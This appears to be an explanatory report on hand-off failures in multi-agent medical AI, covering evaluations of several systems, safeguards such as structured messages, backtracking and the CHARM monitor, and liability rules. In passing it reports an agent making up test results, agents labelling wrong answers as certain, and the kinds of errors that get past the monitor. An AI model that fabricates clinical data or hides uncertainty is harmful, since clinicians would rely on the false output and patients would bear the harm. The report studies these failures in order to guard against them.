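The log limits what any method can find, and many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. In TietAI's system, for example, the missing case file was visible only in the next agent's input. *TelemetrySuffBench* reports that another benchmark, TraceElephant, improved attribution by up to 76.5% by including the agents' inputs and other context. A medical developer should save each agent's input exactly as the agent received it.

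### How Google tested its Personal Health Agent

Google's Personal Health Agent is a research prototype that answers questions about users' wearable data, blood tests and general health. A data science agent analyses the user's measurements, a domain expert agent interprets them medically, and a health coach agent helps the user set goals. An orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results. Heydari, Gu and colleagues tested the parts separately and the system as a whole in *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (*Nature*, October 21, 2026). The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 models, which are now old.

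Eight of the eleven tests evaluated the agents separately, mostly by comparing them with the same Gemini model without the agent's special design. The data science agent's analysis plans scored 75.6%, compared with 53.7% for the plain model, and its code passed 75.5% of tests on the first attempt, compared with 58.4%. The domain expert agent improved much less, scoring 83.6% on more than 2,000 exam questions, compared with 81.8% for the plain model. Users and coaching experts generally preferred the health coach agent to a plain model with coaching instructions.

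The other three tests covered the whole system. In the first, 45 people played the part of users whose real health data the system could read. Each talked with three systems: the Personal Health Agent, a version in which the same three specialist agents answered separately before an orchestrator merged their replies, and a single agent with tools. The Personal Health Agent was the first choice of 46.7% of users, the separate specialists of 28.9%, and the single agent of 24.4%. In the second test, three health coaches read the conversations and rated the systems' overall quality at 72.8%, 64.3% and 54.4%, in the same order. The third test repeated the comparison with simulated users, and the results followed the same pattern.

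The comparison with the separate specialists is the most relevant to hand-offs, because both systems had the same kinds of specialists and differed mainly in how those specialists worked together. It suggests that letting agents use one another's results improved the conversation. But a better rating doesn't show that a resting heart rate calculated by the data science agent reached the user unchanged. To test that, Heydari and colleagues would have needed to compare the agents' messages with the final replies or replace some of the messages. The coaches specialised in fitness and sleep, so they may also have missed medical errors.

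### What the 17% measures

Two days after publication, Diaz (2026) wrote in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, a report for *Becker's Hospital Review*, that the agent "shows safety gaps in 17% of summaries". The figure comes from a test of the domain expert agent alone, which wrote health summaries for 30 people from their questionnaires, wearable data and blood tests. Five doctors rated the potential for harm as none or minimal in 83% of the summaries, mild in 15% and moderate to severe in 2%. The 17% combines the last two groups.

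These percentages are probably shares of the doctors' ratings rather than of the summaries, since one summary out of 30 would already be 3.3%. If all five doctors rated every summary, 2% is about three of 150 ratings. The figure is for potential harm, and no patient used a summary for treatment. It also doesn't measure how often the complete system gives unsafe advice. The coach agent might soften a harmful statement from a summary, repeat it or drop the warning beside it, and testing the domain expert agent alone can't show which happens.

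### Which test shows which fault

| Test | Faults it can show | Faults it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | Errors that change the answer, if the test cases include them | Where an error began, or a lost fact that didn't matter in these cases |
| Each agent alone on correct input | Component faults | Errors caused by the messages an agent actually receives |
| Replacing one message | Hand-offs whose correction restores the right answer | Failures that need two corrections, unless pairs are tested |
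| Tool faults, as in MedToolFault | Failure to recover from bad reads and uncertain writes | Facts lost between agents, or how often tool faults occur in practice |
| Suggestions during a consultation | How easily outside advice changes the diagnosis | Whether an earlier message was wrong or incomplete |
| MAST labels | Common types of failure across many traces | Which failure caused a particular wrong answer |
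| Attribution, as in Who&When | A likely agent and step to investigate | Joint causes, or facts missing from the log |
| Ratings of the parts and the whole, as for Google's agent | Weak agents, and whether users and experts prefer the combined system | Which message lost or changed a fact |

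## Safeguards at the hand-off

If a test shows that the intake agent drops the eGFR, the developer can require the value in every message, let the system go back and retrieve it, or add a later check that might catch the omission. These options catch different faults. Researchers have tested most of them only on benchmark questions, and some only outside medicine.

### Messages with required fields

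An agent that writes a free-text summary decides what the next agent needs to know. A structured message takes part of that decision away from it. The developer fixes a list of fields in advance, and the orchestrator holds the message back until each field has an entry. This mainly targets omissions and weakened warnings. In the cystitis case, the reasoning agent might send the verification agent this message:

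| Field | Entry | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which antibiotic should she take? | The user, word for word |
| Patient | Woman, 81, three days of burning and frequent urination, no fever | Today's clinic note, through the intake agent |
| Drug allergies | None (list checked) | Allergy list |
| Kidney function | eGFR 28 ml per minute, six days ago | Laboratory record (software copied the value) |
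| Other medicines | Not retrieved | No agent has searched the medication list |
| Evidence | Nitrofurantoin is a first choice only if the eGFR is 45 or more | NICE guideline, through the retrieval agent |
| Draft answer | Nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days | Reasoning agent |
| Uncertainty | Only one eGFR result seen, so the low value may be recent | Reasoning agent |
| Open objection | Do not prescribe nitrofurantoin, because the eGFR is below the limit. The treating clinician must settle this. Meanwhile, propose an antibiotic that suits an eGFR of 28. | Retrieval agent, unresolved |

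A free-text summary would probably mention neither allergies nor other medicines. In this hand-off, the allergies entry means that an agent looked and found nothing, and the other medicines entry means that nobody looked. Elina's boundary checks raised some of their false alarms because the software could not tell these two situations apart.

The objection has all four parts of a constraint in Sun and colleagues' scheme. Later agents should be able to add to it but not delete or reword it. Software should also copy values such as the eGFR straight from the record, because a model required to fill in a field may make up a value, as the diagnosis agent in Bedi and colleagues' study made up test results.

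No medical trial appears to have compared structured with free-text hand-offs between agents. The nearest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' study of office tasks. Summaries that had to keep a fixed set of fields weakened the constraint far less often than other summaries did, and they never led to a forbidden action. More than a quarter of the structured messages still lost something, so the fields also need to be checked at the hand-off. Singh and Pawar found that such checks worked well on numbers in financial reports, but those numbers had reference values to compare against.

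The main difficulty with a required hand-off format is deciding which facts to include. A question about a drug calls for kidney function, allergies and other medicines, while a question about a rash calls for different facts. A short list will miss some of them, but a long one will delay harmless questions and fill every message with unneeded entries. The format also can't show that an entry is true, though a date beside each test result at least shows how old it is.

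### Going back for missing evidence

If a required fact is missing, the system needs a way to get it. Ordinary code can call a specialist that the orchestrator skipped, and MedGuard can check what an agent reads from a record, but neither can supply a fact that no agent asked for. In a fixed chain, an agent that notices the fact is missing often has no way to get it.

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Agents*, describe a system, ClinicalAgents, whose orchestrator can send a case back to an earlier stage. Its agents share a *working memory*, which holds the evidence so far, the current hypotheses and the steps already taken. A separate *experience memory* holds guidelines and past cases. The system works as follows:

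1. The agents gather evidence and propose diagnoses.
2. The orchestrator lists any critical evidence that is missing.
3. If the list has even one item, the orchestrator returns to the stage that could supply it, such as imaging for a missing scan.
4. If the case record does not contain the item, the system marks it as unresolved.

The orchestrator chooses each action by trying out several possible continuations and favouring those that shorten the list of missing evidence or raise its confidence in the leading diagnosis. Because the confidence is the model's own estimate, this could also favour steps that raise confidence without making the diagnosis more likely to be correct.

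The experience memory can suggest evidence that the orchestrator has overlooked. It retrieves the $n$ most similar past cases and gives each piece of evidence $e$ that is absent from the current case an importance score,

$$\text{Imp}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,x_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity of past case $i$ to the current one, and $x_i$ is 1 if that case included $e$ and 0 if it did not. Suppose the five closest cases to the woman with cystitis have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first four include an eGFR. The eGFR scores $3.2/5 = 0.64$, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it as missing. If only the first two included it, the score would be 0.34 and the system would say nothing. The method can therefore catch an omission that no agent noticed, but only if the agents or clinicians in earlier cases recorded the fact.

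Ge and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 2,023 cases from MedChain, a benchmark that follows a case through referral, tests, examination, diagnosis and treatment. The system's average score was 0.511, compared with 0.452 for a fixed chain. Test ordering improved most, from 0.387 to 0.482. Diagnosis improved much less, from 0.575 to 0.598, or from 2.88 to 2.99 on the grading model's five-point scale. Adding both memories to the fixed chain, without the ability to go back, raised its average to 0.476. This result doesn't isolate the benefit of a structured record, because the change also added the guidelines and past cases.

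### How often did it go back needlessly?

Among cases where its first hypothesis was wrong, ClinicalAgents backtracked in 83% and reached the right diagnosis in 64%. Out of 100 such cases, 36 stayed wrong, including at least 19 in which the system had backtracked.

The 64% recovery rate is hard to reconcile with the average diagnosis rating of 2.99, on a scale where 4 means mostly accurate and 5 means fully accurate. If a right diagnosis needed at least a 4, and cases that began right stayed right, the average could be this low only if the first hypothesis was wrong in more than nine out of ten cases. Ge and colleagues may have counted partly right diagnoses as recoveries, or calculated the 64% from a different set of cases. They don't report how many cases began wrong.

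The system went back in 83% of the cases where its first hypothesis was wrong, but this figure means little because the paper doesn't report how often the system went back when its first hypothesis was right. A system that always went back would score 100%. Suppose the first hypothesis is wrong in 40 of 100 cases. The system would go back in about 33 of these, but if it also went back in half of the other 60, nearly half of its returns would be unnecessary.

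Some indirect evidence suggests that the system does not go back indiscriminately. Ge and colleagues found that it rarely went back on exam-style questions, which usually contain all the facts, and its gains over other systems there were not statistically significant. Its resource use on MedChain was also moderate, at about 23,400 tokens, 6.6 US cents and just over six minutes per case. That was less than for MedChain-Agents, the next-best system, which took about seven minutes.

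One of the published cases, though, looks like a needless search. The initial information about a woman with advanced cervical cancer already listed hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen by blocked urine, but the system went back twice and ordered an ultrasound, an MRI and a CT scan. The record contained no confirming result, so the system left hydronephrosis unresolved rather than inventing one.

### Calling other agents only when one is unsure

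Another way to reduce hand-off faults is to have fewer hand-offs, by using one agent whenever it is likely to be enough. In October 2026, Hou, Cui and colleagues tried this on questions about medical images in *Learning When to Collaborate*. Their system, SMART-Med, runs on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model small enough for a hospital's own computers. One agent answers the question and labels its answer "certain" or "uncertain". The system returns answers labelled "certain" directly. For the rest, it consults up to three specialist agents, and a moderator makes the final decision.

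The label is the system's only measure of uncertainty, and the researchers trained the agent to use it well. A right answer earned 1 point if the agent was certain and a smaller reward, $\alpha$, if it was uncertain. A wrong answer cost $\beta$ points if the agent was certain and nothing if it was uncertain. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, "certain" is the better label when

$$p - (1-p)\beta \ge \alpha p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha+\beta}.$$

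With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the agent should be certain only if it has at least a 67% chance of being right. Raising $\beta$ to 3 increases this threshold to 86%. The formula doesn't account for whether the specialists would do any better, so the agent can learn to send them questions that they can't answer either.

These are the results when all three systems used the same trained model:

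| System | Multiple choice | Free answers | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.0 |
| Specialists on every question | 77.5% | 66.8% | 4.0 |
| Specialists only when uncertain | 78.1% | 68.5% | 1.2 |

Accuracy improves only slightly, but the number of model calls falls substantially. Hou and colleagues report that random routing scored only 65.0% on multiple choice. A random mix of the first two systems should score between 76.2% and 77.5%, so the 65.0% figure can't come from a fair comparison.

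The danger lies in wrong answers that the agent labels as certain, because no specialist ever sees them. These are the shares of all answers before and after training:

| First answer | Certain, before → after | Uncertain, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.4% → 71.5% | 2.5% → 4.1% |
| Wrong | 28.8% → 8.6% | 5.3% → 15.7% |

Before training, the agent labeled 84% of its wrong answers as certain, so routing on that label would have let most errors through. Training reduced that share to 35%. Even so, about one in nine of the answers it labeled certain was wrong, and no improvement in the specialists could raise accuracy above 91.4%. Not all the test questions were medical. One of the paper's two worked examples is about observation stations on a map of volcanic mudflows.

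This safeguard would probably fail in the cystitis case, because an agent that was not given the eGFR would have nothing to lower its confidence. A developer could instead send a question to more agents whenever a required field is empty, regardless of the agent's confidence, but Hou and colleagues did not test this rule.

### Monitoring every stage

A monitor can also run alongside the agents and compare their messages. Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, built one called CHARM to catch false statements that later stages accept and build on. Each stage may follow sensibly from the one before, so a check on a single stage can find nothing wrong. CHARM combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

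- A fact score, $f$, from a small model that judges whether the retrieved evidence supports the stage's output.
- A drift score, $d$, which rises when the meaning of the text shifts unexpectedly between stages.
- A confidence score, $c$, which rises when the model becomes surer than its earlier stages would suggest.

The monitor stops the system when

$$0.4f + 0.4d + 0.2c \ge 0.55.$$

No single score can set off the alarm, because even a fact score of 1 contributes only 0.4. This limits false alarms, but an error that only one of the three detects will pass. (Mishra reports that the fact score alone caught 61.2% of errors in one test set, which must have involved a different threshold.)

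After an alarm, the system can search again, consult a separate agent with its own reference source, or rerun the stages after the last clean one. The monitor adds about 0.2 seconds per stage. A new search adds 0.3 seconds, consulting the separate agent doubles the computation, and a rerun takes 1.8 times as much computation as the original run.

Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs of a GPT-4o system. CHARM caught 89.4% of the errors within one stage of their introduction and raised false alarms in 5.3% of clean runs. If one run in twenty contained such an error, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false. Detection fell to 84.1% on one test set when the search results also included documents that resembled the right one but were wrong. Medical guidelines could cause the same problem, since an old and a new version may differ only in a number.

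Mishra used only general-knowledge questions, with no medical data, and recommends setting new thresholds for each field. Some of the planted errors imitated deliberate attacks. The most realistic test used 50 runs in which errors arose without being planted. CHARM flagged 38 of them (76%), although it had flagged every planted error before the final stage. The other 12 errors appeared only when the system wrote its final answer, after the last comparison between stages. A medical system's synthesis step corresponds to this stage, so it would need its own check.

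CHARM would probably also miss the lost eGFR, because the retrieved evidence supports the recommendation and the topic never drifts.

### What a reviewing clinician needs to see

Developers often name a clinician as the final safeguard. But a clinician who sees only "nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day, consistent with guideline, verified" has little reason to look up the patient's kidney function. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has warned of a very similar case, in which an AI system could make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician might be unable to verify the inputs (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

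A useful review screen would therefore show more than the answer and its reasons:

- the patient facts that could change the answer, with their dates and links to the record
- any facts that the system looked for and did not find, or never looked for
- the passage of the guideline that applies, including its conditions
- unresolved objections in their original words
- which agents ran, and what each of them received.

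The last item helps the clinician recognise false consensus among agents that all read the same incomplete summary. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* covers part of this list, calling for enough information to support sound clinical decisions. This information may include data sources and how the evidence was graded.

Even a good screen may not overcome *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without help and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Image highlights showing what the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this drop,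 even though they sometimes pointed to plainly irrelevant features.

That study involved a single model. In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that agreement among agents may make clinicians still more likely to defer. This is plausible, but their narrative review of 21 articles doesn't measure the effect. The remedies they collect include displays that emphasise uncertainty, a required way to record disagreement, and human approval for critical actions but not routine ones. Limiting approval to critical actions saves review time, and clinicians who have to approve every answer may start to do so without reading.

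### What I-PASS achieved

Like AI agents, doctors can leave out important information when they hand patients over to a colleague at the end of a shift. The I-PASS programme gives doctors a fixed order for this conversation: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied a handoff program across 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handoff conversations took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the program was introduced.

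Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The study compared each hospital with its own earlier results and had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. The programme also included training, observation with feedback and a campaign to keep doctors using it, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the format.

The comparison supports the idea that a fixed structure can reduce omissions without making hand-offs longer. It is weaker evidence that the same structure would work between agents. A doctor who receives a patient has been trained to consider kidney function in an 81-year-old, and can ask the first doctor a question, open the record or go to the bedside. An agent may have none of these options unless the developer provides them. Repeating the message back is also a weaker test for an agent, since a language model can restate an incomplete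 summary perfectly.

Another advantage of I-PASS is that researchers measured what happened to patients. In a November review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. To test structured hand-offs between agents, researchers could randomly assign cases to the two message formats, keep everything else the same, and have clinicians count the harmful errors in the answers.

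### Who is responsible

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals and not patients, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, and recommends giving the professional relevant information about the patient, including any missing or unexpected input values. In the cystitis case, the missing eGFR would be such a value, but the system can report it only if some component detects that it is missing.

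The guidance covers what the software is for and what the professional can review, but sets no separate rules for messages between agents. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Any such framework would still not cover health care AI that does not meet the definition of a device.

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as many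 medical devices.

The Act, too, regulates the system as a whole and has no special rules for systems of several agents. Its closest provision requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access it needs to meet its duties. If a hospital technology company buys its intake agent from another firm, the provision could require that firm to disclose how the agent writes summaries, but it does not require anyone to test whether the next agent receives the eGFR.

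The AMA published recommendations, which are not law. It released its issue brief on October 29, 2026, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026), and a related policy followed in November. The brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). It also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can shift the cost of a claim between parties, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

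In its November policy, the AMA asks for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Where a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a product, the AMA would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors. Bettelheim, however, describes a death in Alabama where the developer of a heart-screening tool avoided liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors.

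Neither the three press reports on the brief nor Bettelheim's report on the policy describes a rule for dividing responsibility among the makers of different agents. Xie and colleagues conclude that current regulation does not adequately settle who is responsible when decisions are spread across several agents. Suppose one company made the intake agent in the cystitis case, another made the reasoning agent, and the hospital connected them. The first company could point out that its summary was accurate, and the second could point out that its answer fit the summary. To show where the eGFR was lost, the patient's lawyer would need a trace that recorded both what each agent received and what it wrote.
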